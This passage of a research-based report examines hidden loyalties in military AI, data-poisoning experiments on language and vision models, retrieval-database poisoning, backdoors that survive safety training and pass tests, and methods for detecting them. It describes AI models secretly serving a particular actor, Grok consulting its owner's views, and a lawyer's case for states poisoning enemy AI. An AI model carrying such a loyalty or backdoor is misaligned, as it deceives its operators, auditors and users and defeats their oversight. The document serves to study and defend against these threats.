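The change was also unusually easy to spot because it affected answers about baseball, which thousands of strangers could read. If an edit to a classified system affected only a few summaries, far fewer people would read them, and those readers might have no reason to find them odd. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies, including xAI.

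### The argument about hidden loyalties

A colleague with access can read a prompt and see what has changed, but a loyalty trained into the model itself would be much harder to see. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that people inside an AI company or a government could give military AI a hidden loyalty and use it to seize power. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon and colleagues, 2026) defines such a model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without the knowledge of its operators, auditors or users. A model with a broad hidden loyalty could judge when to act, without the trigger that a backdoor needs.

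A coup needs many helpers, and plots have failed because soldiers and officials refused to take part. Davidson and his co-authors expect armed forces and governments to replace more and more of these people with AI, which might not refuse if someone had trained it to obey the plotters. Their argument also requires that a few people control the training, that they can hide the model's loyalty from everyone who tests it, and that the model or its successors gain real power, such as control of weapons. If any of these premises fails, the plotters need human helpers again or risk exposure.

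Secrecy matters less for a head of state than for an AI company's staff. In the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson said that a president could openly have military AI built to obey the president, and might claim a legal basis for it. Company staff would have to conceal what they had done, which Davidson considers much harder.

He raised several objections to the company version himself. Today's models behave too erratically for anyone to be confident of hiding a loyalty in them. Someone might keep a copy of the model and expose the loyalty five years later with a new test, or find it in old training records. Armed forces would also use hundreds of specialised systems rather than hand all their weapons to one general-purpose model, and their contractors and security staff, who already worry about foreign tampering, would check the designs.

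The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, added that a company able to train a model to hide one loyalty should worry that the model was also hiding aims of its own. Davidson replied that the company could hold back some tests that it had never trained the model to pass. But he agreed that a company with this worry might hesitate to deploy its model throughout the armed forces.

These objections are strong against a coup in the near future, but weaker against more modest uses of a hidden loyalty. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* raises the possibility that a model could overlook intelligence that incriminated a favoured person. A model could do this without controlling any weapons if it were among the tools that analysts rely on, as language models already are.

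*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that defenders have advantages. A limited number of people could plausibly benefit from a hidden loyalty. The essay suggests about 25 high-priority candidates, or between 500 and 2,000 if every technical insider counts, so testers could check a model for loyalty to each one. A plotter is also unlikely to control several companies at once, so a government could have rival models check each other's work. That requires rivals of similar ability, and the essay predicts that one company will pull ahead. It also requires more than one supplier, and the Pentagon had been relying on only one inside classified systems.

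The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, points out that the government bodies able to test these models all belong to the executive branch. They have good reason to look for loyalty to a company or a foreign state, but little reason to check whether a model is loyal to their own superiors. The foundation wants Congress to set up its own evaluator. It also concedes that the access needed to test a model can be used to influence it, and an evaluator under Congress might be tempted to do so too.

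Later research partly supports the argument. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) planted a secret loyalty in small models and found that outside questioning mostly missed it, while a check of the training data flagged it. This suggests that such a loyalty is easier to hide from customers than from colleagues who can see the data.

Nobody has publicly reported a planted loyalty in a military model. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering some political questions. *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, a summary of the paper by Kwon and colleagues, reports that xAI called this unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of who had made it. If so, a model can favour its owner without anyone having planned it, and someone who did plant a loyalty could claim that it was unintended.

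### Why the known cases are a poor sample

Teixeira's documents reached the public, Grok's users saw its answers, and five of the 12 NSA cases came to light through admissions or polygraphs. Known cases therefore underrepresent insiders who neither confess nor do anything outsiders can see, such as someone who quietly copies a target list for a foreign service.

Suppose 100 insiders leak secrets and another 100 sell them, and investigators catch half of the leakers but only a tenth of the sellers. The record would then contain 50 leakers and 10 sellers, so leaking would look five times as common as selling. Real detection rates are unknown, so nobody can work out the true proportions from the known cases.

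Slow detection also hides cases. A 2010 count of NSA abuses would have missed the employee who searched for his girlfriend's number in 2004, because he did not admit it until 2011. The average time to detection among known cases probably understates the true average, because it excludes cases that will take many more years to surface or never will.

Detecting misuse also depends on the employer looking for it. The NSA kept search records and gave polygraphs, so it found cases that an agency without either would have missed. If a system does not record what its users do, as with an Army prototype that officials criticised in 2025, the absence of known misuse is very weak evidence that none occurred.

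Even proven cases may stay private. The NSA disclosed the details of its 12 proven cases of deliberate abuse in a letter because a senator asked for them. *Details Reveal NSA Track Record Of Flagrant Abuse* (2013), a post on the technology blog Techdirt, reports that President Obama had not long before treated the absence of deliberate abuse as a sign that the safeguards worked. It concludes from the details that there were probably many more cases. That is a fair guess, since many of the 12 came to light by luck or confession, but the letter doesn't show how many more there were.

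### What a larger user base changes

Maven's growth from about 20,000 users to more than 100,000 makes it much more likely that at least one user is a bad insider, even if the new users are as trustworthy as the old ones. If each of N users independently has the same chance p of misusing the system in a year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is one in 100,000, a figure chosen only for illustration, that chance is about 18 percent for 20,000 users and 63 percent for 100,000.

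Users differ in what they can see, so the total number of users overstates the danger if most new accounts have narrow permissions. But growth also makes misuse harder to catch. A monitoring program that wrongly flags one honest user in 1,000 each month would produce about 20 false alarms among 20,000 users and 100 among 100,000. Someone has to review each alarm and decide whether the unusual search had a good reason. Leaks are also harder to trace when thousands of people have opened the document.

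A system with many users usually serves several organisations. By emptywheel's count, half of the 12 NSA cases appear to involve staff of other agencies. The agency that runs a system may see a strange search without knowing that the user is going through a divorce, and the supervisor who knows about the divorce never sees the search. In Teixeira's unit, the people with the most worrying information worked beside him and still did not pass it on. When the supervisor and the system's owner are in different organisations, there is one more point at which such information may not be passed on.

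The danger from insiders who change a system depends much less on how many ordinary users it has, because few of those users can edit a model's instructions or move the threshold for a target list. Having more users makes a crude change more likely to be noticed, as happened with Grok, but a change that nobody notices affects everyone who relies on the system.

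## Experiments on poisoned training data

An insider needs access to a system to edit a model's instructions, but someone who corrupts the model's training data may not, because the system's owner collects the data and feeds it in. Researchers have measured how much corrupted data this takes, with results ranging from a few hundred documents among billions of words to almost half of a collection of photographs.

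### How outside material reaches a model

Most of a language model's training data comes from the public web. Developers scrape far more text than anyone could read, then clean it with automatic filters. In *Data Poisoning Primer*, a report for the Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), a think tank in Tel Aviv, Hershkovitz (2026) points out that cleaning can also hide tampering by removing the oddities that might have revealed it.

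Image models usually need labels as well. People, often contractors, mark what each picture shows, and a model trained on pictures of tanks labelled as lorries will tend to repeat the mistake. Labels can also be wrong without an attacker, as one source said of the labels used to train Lavender.

Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of examples of the work they want it to do. Hershkovitz considers these sets easier to influence because they are small and narrow. But an armed force can guard these sets better than the web, and the Pentagon customises models with its own data.

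Outside material can also reach a model after training. Many systems let a language model look up documents in a reference database before it answers, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. A false document in the database can affect the next answer without any retraining. The damage is easier to undo, because deleting the document removes it from later searches.

### Tampering with public datasets

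Until 2023, most research on data poisoning assumed that an attacker could get material into a large dataset. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption on ten public datasets in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. These datasets were lists of links to pictures, mostly with captions. Anyone training a model downloads the pictures later, when the content behind a link may have changed.

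The researchers calculated that $60 would have bought them control of 0.01 percent of the pictures in either of two large datasets. That is about 41,000 pictures in the smaller dataset, which had about 408 million entries. They then replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025 percent, in their own copy of the smaller dataset and trained a model on it. The model misclassified their target picture 60 percent of the time.

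The researchers did not alter anything that other people would download. They also looked for signs that someone had already exploited the weakness and found none. In one dataset, the only suspicious address turned out to be showing advertisements.

Six of the ten datasets later adopted integrity checks, which compare each downloaded picture with a digital fingerprint of the original. These checks also reject pictures that a website has merely resized. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper still had no such checks. The researchers found a related weakness in the periodic copies of Wikipedia that many developers train on. A copy can preserve a false edit even after moderators have removed it from the site.

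The study's prices and gaps are several years old. It still has historical value because it showed that an outsider with little money could have added material to data that people were using.

### The 250-document study

Earlier experiments on language models assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1 percent. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether an attack's success depends on that percentage.

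For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). Half of the models, spread evenly over four sizes, read about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so the larger ones read much more text. The rest, all of the two smallest sizes, read either half or twice as many tokens per parameter. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 corrupted documents into each model's training data to create a backdoor that would make the model write gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared.

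With 100 poisoned documents, the backdoor did not work reliably in any model. With 250, it worked in models of every size, although the largest had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers measured the gibberish by its perplexity, or how unpredictable each token is. They counted an increase of 50 as a successful attack, and the increase at the end of training was over 200. Without the phrase, the models wrote normally.

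The researchers chose gibberish because it is easy to measure before a model has been fine-tuned. It is also fairly harmless, since a user would notice it at once. In further experiments, they taught a model to switch from English to German and fine-tuned two others to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. The number of corrupted examples again mattered far more than their share of the data, and in one fine-tuning experiment this held even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. The pattern therefore extends to a harmful behaviour, but only in fine-tuning, where an attacker would have to reach a smaller and usually better guarded set of data.

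The corrupted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. If a model with P parameters is trained on 20P tokens, the corrupted share of its training data is 420,000 ÷ 20P, which halves each time the model doubles in size.

| Parameters | Tokens of training text | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed to reach 0.1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,000 |
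| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00105% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

If a developer treated contamination below 0.001 percent as safe, the 250 documents would count as unsafe in the two smaller models and safe in the two larger ones, but the backdoor worked in all four. A developer who thought an attacker needed 0.1 percent would have expected an attack on the largest model to take about 155,000 documents, more than 600 times the 250 that were enough.

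A percentage threshold therefore makes a dataset seem safer than it is, especially a large one. The number of corrupted documents that get past the filters is a more useful measure. If a filter had caught 60 percent of the 250 corrupted documents, only 100 would have remained, too few for the attack to work in these experiments. Other behaviours may need more or fewer documents.

The researchers did not test whether a backdoor planted this early would survive the safety training that commercial models later undergo. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor that switched languages. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for models above 13 billion parameters or for more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code. It also argues that attackers are limited less by the number of documents than by the difficulty of getting a developer to include them at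 all.

Carlini and colleagues' results suggest that poisoning some public datasets was not very hard. But an attacker who wanted to affect a targeting system would also have to guess which commercial model an armed force would adopt, perhaps years ahead, and plant a behaviour that still mattered after the force had customised the model.

### Pictures of vehicles and images from above

The models that pick out vehicles in drone video learn from labelled pictures, and attacks on these models have had mixed results. For *AutoDetect* (2025), Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch applied research organisation, collected 1,456 pictures of tanks, military lorries and civilian cars. They trained two widely used detectors on versions of this set in which they had added a visible mark to some pictures and changed the labels.

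With 20 percent of the pictures corrupted, the attack succeeded at most 10 percent of the time. With 40 percent corrupted, the highest success rate was 52 percent, but that detector's accuracy score on ordinary pictures fell from 94 to about 72, which testers would probably notice. The detectors also made the same mistakes on many unmarked pictures, so it was hard to tell how much the mark contributed. The researchers doubted that the attack was practical but considered a success rate of this size a risk worth avoiding.

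Percentages exaggerate the difference between the Dutch experiment's 40 percent requirement and the result of the 250-document study. The Dutch dataset had only 1,456 pictures, so 20 percent of it was fewer than 300. The experiment shows that a few hundred corrupted pictures had little effect in a small dataset, but it doesn't establish how many an attacker would need in a dataset of a million.

Vehicles in drone images are often small shapes against a large background. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *OOBA* that attacks designed for ordinary photographs are poorly suited to such images. Their attack for overhead images made detectors misplace or misclassify objects, and it outperformed earlier methods on two public datasets. Overhead detectors may have seemed safer partly because few researchers had tried to attack them.

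An attacker who can only corrupt data fares worse in *BadDet+* (2026), a study of object detectors in general. Existing attacks kept failing in realistic tests even after the researchers greatly increased the share of corrupted pictures. The researchers' own stronger attack adds a penalty during training, which presumably requires control over how the model is trained. A supplier has that control, but a stranger who posts pictures online does not.

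Several organisations can train one model on radar images together while each keeps its own images private, which might suit allies with secrets to protect. *Noise-Aware and Dynamically Adaptive Federated Defense Framework for SAR Image Target Recognition* (2026) explains that the noise in radar images makes subtle tampering hard to tell from harmless variation. Each ally would depend on data it could not inspect, and even if it could, tampering would be hard to detect.

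### Poisoned reference databases

PoisonedRAG, an attack that Zou and colleagues presented at a security conference in 2025, targets the documents a language model looks up. The researchers added a small number of passages to a database and got the model to give an answer they had chosen. According to *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025), which proposes a defence, it was the first attack of its kind.

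Defences soon worked well against PoisonedRAG, but not against later attacks. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), one defence cut PoisonedRAG's success rate on a public set of questions from 83 to 1 percent, but cut a newer attack's rate only from 98 to 74 percent. Another defence, which tried to identify the planted passages, caught none from the newer attack and wrongly flagged about a fifth of the clean passages.

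Such scores can mislead. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) warns of shortcuts in the benchmarks for these defences. A defence may rank most planted passages as more suspicious than most clean ones, but any cut-off may still let in too many planted passages or throw out too many clean ones. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) argues that the attack success rate can hide failures, because blocking the attacker's answer does not guarantee that the user gets the right one. If an analyst asks whether a building is now a school and the system finds nothing useful, the attacker may succeed without the system saying anything false.

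These experiments used public benchmarks, not live systems. A military database should be harder to add to than a public one, but much of an intelligence archive consists of intercepted messages, captured documents and social media posts that the adversary wrote. An adversary who suspects that someone is listening can add false statements to the archive just by talking. Armies have long deceived eavesdroppers this way, and human analysts learned to be suspicious, but the experiments suggest that a language model may be easier to fool.

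### Whether the threat is still hypothetical

Hershkovitz's INSS report, which the Israeli cyber directorate and defence ministry supported, says that data poisoning is "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability". It presents four cases as real-world examples, but two are research.

One example is the work of Carlini and colleagues, which the report introduces as poisoning by "technically sophisticated adversaries", although they were researchers and changed no public dataset. The other example is a 2018 laboratory study of a model that sets doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. Corrupted data changed the recommended dose for three quarters of patients by an average of 93 percent, but no patient received those doses.

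The other two cases happened outside a laboratory. In 2016 Twitter users fed abuse to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours because it was repeating the abuse. Tay learned directly from strangers, so it is a poor guide to models trained on data their developers have collected and filtered.

The Pravda network, a group of Russian-linked websites, is more relevant because a state may be behind it. Investigators found more than 1,900 links to its sites in 44 language editions of Wikipedia. This is good evidence that someone placed propaganda where AI developers collect text. The investigators also say the operation "successfully poisons AI training data", citing chatbots that repeated the network's claims without a warning. But a chatbot that searches the web can repeat a claim it has just looked up, so its answers alone do not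 show that anyone corrupted its training.

Elsewhere, the report says that attacks at the various stages of training remain "largely theoretical" in language models that people use. Its chapter on military systems describes what poisoning could do to target recognition, satellites and logistics, but cites no confirmed incident. One of its examples is an experiment in which stickers made a model misread a stop sign, but that model had been trained normally, so the attack was not poisoning.

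Nobody has publicly confirmed a case of data poisoning in a deployed targeting system. Hershkovitz's claim is fair for public chatbots and the open web, but the public evidence on targeting systems still consists of experiments and reasoning about what an enemy might do. The lack of confirmed cases is only mildly reassuring, because errors caused by poisoning can look like ordinary errors.

### Poisoning as a weapon for states

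The INSS chapter on military systems repeatedly cites *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), which also reports no incident. Its author, Aaron Conti, is a US Army lawyer who wrote it in a personal capacity for the Lieber Institute's law-of-war blog at the West Point military academy. He argues that American agencies should corrupt the training data of Chinese and Russian military AI before a war, so that the AI misidentifies American equipment or misreads the battlefield.

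Conti argues that data poisoning qualifies as covert action under Title 50 of the US Code, even in peacetime, and that intelligence agencies could lead an operation with the Pentagon's technical support. Title 50, which covers war and national defence, defines covert action as activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad without the US government acknowledging its role. The president must approve each operation in a formal finding and notify Congress.

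On this view, the law of armed conflict does not bind such an operation in peacetime, but planners should follow its principles as a matter of policy. The principle of distinction would limit them to corrupting military systems, and necessity would require a concrete military advantage. Proportionality forbids attacks likely to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the advantage, so Conti wants the corrupted behaviour to appear only in clearly defined military situations.

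Proportionality is the weakest part of the argument. To judge it, planners need to predict how the enemy's model will behave, but they would probably never see the finished model or the data the enemy added later. In the Dutch experiment, the researchers controlled everything and still got errors on pictures without the mark. A model that has learned to mistake American tanks for lorries might also mistake lorries for tanks, including some carrying civilians. The applicable law may also change before the sabotage takes effect, because data corrupted in peacetime could cause a wrong strike during a war, when the law of armed conflict does apply.

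Conti acknowledges some of this danger, noting that an enemy might keep using a model it knew to be unreliable and blame the United States for the resulting civilian deaths. Conti still sees an advantage in making enemy commanders distrust their own AI, since they might return to slower human decisions. But if an enemy retaliated, American commanders could also come to distrust their AI, and Conti considers the United States particularly vulnerable because its military relies on open-source, commercial and foreign data.

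The article is good evidence that at least one military lawyer thinks data poisoning is usable and lawful, but not that the United States or anyone else has done it. Conti supports the claim that placing agents in foreign laboratories to corrupt data is "not hypothetical" with figures on how many Chinese AI students stay in America after their doctorates. Those figures suggest that both countries' intelligence services would have people to approach, but they don't show that any model in service has been corrupted.

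## Experiments on backdoored models and their detection

A supplier or insider who runs a model's training can plant a backdoor more directly than someone who can only corrupt the training data, because they also control the training procedure and the finished model. The Pentagon adopts and customises commercial models, so it needs a way to find backdoors in models that others have trained. Researchers study this problem by planting backdoors and then trying to find them, so their results apply best to the kinds of backdoor they have thought to build.

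### Why a backdoored model passes its tests

A buyer usually tests a model on examples that the supplier has not seen. In *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), the buyer accepts the model if its accuracy on these examples reaches a target. This rule sets no condition on other inputs. If the backdoor's trigger doesn't occur in ordinary data, the test contains no example of it, and a backdoored model can score as well as a clean one.

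The three researchers trained a model to recognise American road signs, with a backdoor that made it read stop signs as speed-limit signs when a certain mark was present. Its accuracy on ordinary signs fell by less than 1 percent. They then retrained it on Swedish signs, as a buyer might adapt a model for a new job, and its accuracy still dropped by 25 percent on average when the mark appeared. These image models were small by today's standards, but the second result shows that retraining a model for a new use may not remove a backdoor.

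Backdoored language models can also pass standard tests. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) built about 800 backdoored models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. Their average accuracy on four standard tests was within about 2.5 percent of that of clean versions. Scores on the truthfulness test changed by up to 10 percent, but a buyer would need a clean version of the same model to notice.

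Testers cannot reliably find a backdoor just by trying more inputs, because there are too many possible inputs. A language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens can receive about 3 × 10²² different sequences of five tokens, and testing a million of them every second would take about a billion years. Detection methods therefore have to narrow the search or look for signs of tampering inside the model.

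### Sleeper Agents and the limits of safety training

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic tested whether the safety training that commercial developers give their models before release would remove a backdoor. They trained some language models to respond to a trigger with a fixed hostile sentence, and others to respond to one by putting security flaws into the code they wrote.

The researchers then applied the standard methods of fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewards good behaviour, and adversarial training, in which trainers provoke bad behaviour and penalise it. The hidden behaviour could survive all three, according to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field. In some cases adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they looked safer in tests but were not.

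Trainers can correct only the behaviour they see, and backdoored behaviour does not appear without its trigger. This is probably why training can fail to remove a backdoor, and it is also why accuracy tests miss it.

Later work has made the result look less bleak. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to predict when it is about to misbehave. On models like those in *Sleeper Agents*, the probes reached an AUROC above 99 percent. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen bad case higher than a randomly chosen good one, so 50 percent is no better than guessing. Some of the probes worked even though they were built without examples of the trigger. But these probes react when the trigger appears, so they can monitor a system in use but can't be used to inspect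 a model before buying it.

Specialised training has also removed some backdoors without knowledge of the trigger. Cutting out parts of the model is less dependable. Hughes and colleagues tested this on models with a backdoor that made them comply with harmful requests. They removed half of the attention heads, components that relate different parts of a text to each other. The backdoor's success rate fell from about 21 to 10 percent, and the models kept roughly three quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. A different backdoor, which made answers hostile in tone, weakened only about as fast as the models' general ability. When the researchers removed 90 percent of the heads, this second backdoor worked more often than before, although the models by then did little better than chance on the knowledge test.

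### The proof that some backdoors are undetectable

A mathematical result limits what any detector can achieve. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagined a bank that pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it get any decision it wants by making a tiny change to an application. The researchers proved two theorems about whether the bank could detect the backdoor.

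The first result covers a bank that can only send inputs to the model and read its answers. The company can build a backdoored version of any classifier, and no efficient method will find even one input on which the two versions differ. A method is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. The proof relies on digital signatures, which people can check but cannot forge without the key. Someone without the key cannot make a new doctored application, even after seeing several.

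The second theorem is stronger because it holds even when the bank can see everything, including the model's weights and training data, but it covers only two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and neural networks with a single hidden layer. Training for both starts from random numbers. The company follows the agreed procedure exactly but secretly chooses those numbers, and no efficient test can distinguish the result from an honestly trained model.

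Both theorems assume that certain problems are hard to solve. The first requires signatures that nobody can forge. The second requires that certain problems about high-dimensional grids, called lattices, have no efficient solution. For the neural network, the problem that must be hard is instead equivalent to finding a hidden cluster in a random web of connections. Most cryptographers accept assumptions of this kind, but nobody has proved them.

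The second theorem does not cover the large language models or deep vision models that armies use, so someone with those models' weights might always be able to find a backdoor. Neither theorem implies that a typical attacker's backdoor is undetectable. The paper also discusses defences that do not require detecting a backdoor. A buyer could supply the random numbers used in training and demand a mathematical proof that the supplier followed the training procedure, but this works only if the supplier provides computing power and not expertise. A buyer could also add random noise to each input, but would need to know roughly how large the attacker's changes to the input are.

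Two of the same researchers later proved that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024, *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*). For example, suppose a program adds numbers correctly except on a random 15 percent of inputs. To find x + y, a user picks a random number u and has the program calculate x + u, then y − u, then the sum of the two results. The chance that any of the three steps fails is under half, so repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer almost always gives the right total, even if the program is wrong about x + y itself.

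Their method requires the true answers to follow a fairly simple mathematical pattern, such as a linear formula. It needs only the model's answers, not its weights, which would suit many buyers. But recognising a tank in a photograph follows no known formula of this kind, so the proof offers little immediate help with targeting. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) studied a different setting, where the attacker's method must work for a randomly chosen trigger. It found that, with limited computing power, defence is easier than learning the task from scratch for some classes of model, but impossible for classes complex enough that a model's workings can be hidden.

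*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) examines whether attackers whose only influence is through the labels on poisoned data could plant an undetectable backdoor. Training installs a hidden rule by learning it from labelled examples, so a defender with the weights and equally many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. These attackers therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. In experiments on four language models with 7 billion to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

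Kaneko's proof assumes that the defender has examples of the trigger, which a buyer inspecting a model with a dormant backdoor usually lacks. It also covers reconstructing the backdoor's rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. Still, it narrows the threat from the 2022 theorems, whose backdoors require the attacker to control the randomness of training or the finished model. Someone who can only mislabel data lacks the control that a supplier or an insider has.

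### The TrojAI programme

The largest public effort to detect backdoors was TrojAI, a programme announced in 2019 by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. Sawers (2026) reports in *Trojan force* that the programme's summary gives the example of a model that distinguishes soldiers from civilians but, because of a backdoor, classifies a soldier with a certain insignia as a civilian.

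Research teams submitted detectors, and government testers ran them on clean and backdoored models that the teams had not seen. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters. It is fast but became much less effective as models grew. Trigger inversion tries to work backwards to the trigger, which takes far more computing power but was arguably the most successful approach, especially on larger models.

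In a 2024 round on language models, the best detectors from four teams reached an AUROC of 1.0, meaning they perfectly separated clean models from backdoored ones. That round included only backdoors that worked more than 95 percent of the time. When the testers later tried the same four detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the results varied widely, and the worst was close to chance. In a similar check on an earlier round, which used question-answering models, the typical detector's AUROC fell by less than 0.05. Twelve models are too few to show why the two rounds differed, but a perfect score did not guarantee good results on backdoors outside the original test.

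Detectors also tended to fit the peculiarities of each round. Many were very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each training step. Combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining those from one team, which suggests that different methods miss different backdoors.

False alarms persisted throughout the programme, partly because clean models can develop weaknesses that resemble backdoors. For example, if most training pictures of cows show them on grass, a model may learn to look for the grass. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses "natural Trojans". An alarm about one is false because nobody planted it, but an enemy who discovered the weakness could still exploit it. A buyer might therefore be right to reject the model even though the supplier had not tampered with it.

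The programme did not test AI agents that act on their own or models with more than about 7 billion parameters. Its final report, which followed seven years of work, calls large language models a "security crisis" and says that completely removing a backdoor is still an unsolved problem.

### Microsoft's scanner and other recent tests

Less than two weeks after IARPA's report, Microsoft researchers published a scanner that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports that backdoored models are especially good at memorising the examples used to plant the backdoor. The scanner therefore gets a model to repeat fragments of its training data, picks out recurring phrases, and tests whether any of them sharply changes the model's answers to ordinary questions.

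Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed sentence. It detected 36 (88 percent) and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models with a backdoor that made them write insecure code. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The researchers had planted all but two of the 47 backdoors themselves, so an independent test could easily give a lower detection rate.

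The Microsoft team compared its scanner with two rivals on backdoored versions of one model with 8 billion parameters. Microsoft's scanner found 83 percent of them, while the rivals found 77 percent and 42 percent. Both rivals did worse than their makers had reported, and the weaker one worked on these backdoors only if the tester already knew the hidden behaviour.

Finding a token that produces a feared behaviour may not prove that anyone planted a backdoor. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes and colleagues assumed that a defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to fear, as an auditor looking for a hidden loyalty might. They ranked the planted trigger and about 24,000 random tokens by how often each produced the behaviour. The trigger ranked in the top three in 17 of 28 cases and first in 14; in the other 14, at least one random token ranked above it. Three search methods that were more sophisticated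 never found the trigger.

Many of the other high-ranking tokens were ordinary jailbreaks, inputs that make a model ignore its safety training without any backdoor. On one model, 97 percent of the random tokens had the same effect as the trigger, so the trigger's first-place ranking did not distinguish it from them. A further check on the model's internal workings removed most of these false positives. But the researchers had put the trigger on the list themselves, so the experiment measured whether a searcher would recognise the trigger on trying it, not whether the searcher would ever try it. A searcher can feasibly try every single token in a vocabulary, but not every phrase.

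Triggers defined by a meaning rather than a fixed string are even harder to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known hidden behaviour to the circumstances that set it off. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a method on a public copy of a *Sleeper Agents* model. The phrases it ranked highest were close in meaning to the trigger, which would give an investigator a good lead. None of them activated the backdoor, so they would not be proof.

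### How false alarms swamp true finds

Small tests can't measure false-alarm rates precisely. A scanner that wrongly flags 5 percent of clean models would still have about an even chance of flagging none of 13, because 0.95¹³ is about 0.51. Even at a rate of 20 percent, it would flag none about one time in 18. Microsoft's result is therefore compatible with a false-alarm rate anywhere from zero to about 20 percent.

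The false-positive rate can also change when clean models differ from those used to set the scanner's threshold. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports a detector that flagged two of six clean models because their makers had trained them with a lower learning rate. After a correction, it flagged no clean models and still found every backdoored model in that test. However, the threshold for one family of models was based on a single clean example.

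The number of false alarms also depends on what counts as an alarm. The scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) declared none of five clean models backdoored but marked all five "suspicious", so its false-alarm rate was zero or 100 percent, depending on whether someone must investigate a "suspicious" mark.

Suppose a defence ministry scans 10,000 models from public repositories, of which 10 have a backdoor. The rate of one in 1,000 is invented, since nobody knows the real one. A scanner that detects 88 percent of backdoors would find about nine of them. The number of false alarms depends on how often it wrongly flags one of the 9,990 clean models.

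| False-alarm rate | False alarms | True finds | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 500 | about 9 | 1.7% |
| 1% | about 100 | about 9 | 8% |
| 0.1% | about 10 | about 9 | 47% |

If h is the hit rate (the share of backdoors found), f the false-alarm rate and b the share of models with a backdoor, the share of alarms that are real is hb ÷ (hb + f(1 − b)). When b is tiny, f matters far more than h. In the table's example, raising the hit rate from 88 to 100 percent would add one true find, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 5 to 1 percent would spare the ministry 400 investigations. To show with 95 percent confidence that the false-alarm rate was below 0.1 percent, a scanner's makers would have to test about 3,000 clean models without one false alarm.

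A scanner is much more useful when there is already reason to suspect tampering. If intelligence suggested a one in ten chance that a supplier had tampered with a model, an alarm from a scanner with a 1 percent false-alarm rate would raise the chance to about 91 percent, assuming the scanner can detect that kind of backdoor.

### When the buyer has only an interface

Many commercial suppliers sell access to a model through an interface, or API, which accepts questions and returns answers while the weights stay with the supplier. Buyers with only this access cannot use most of the detectors described so far. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) states that the company's scanner needs the model files and does not work on models available only through an API. The first undetectability theorem also covers these buyers, and it applies to any classifier, not only to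 two simple kinds.

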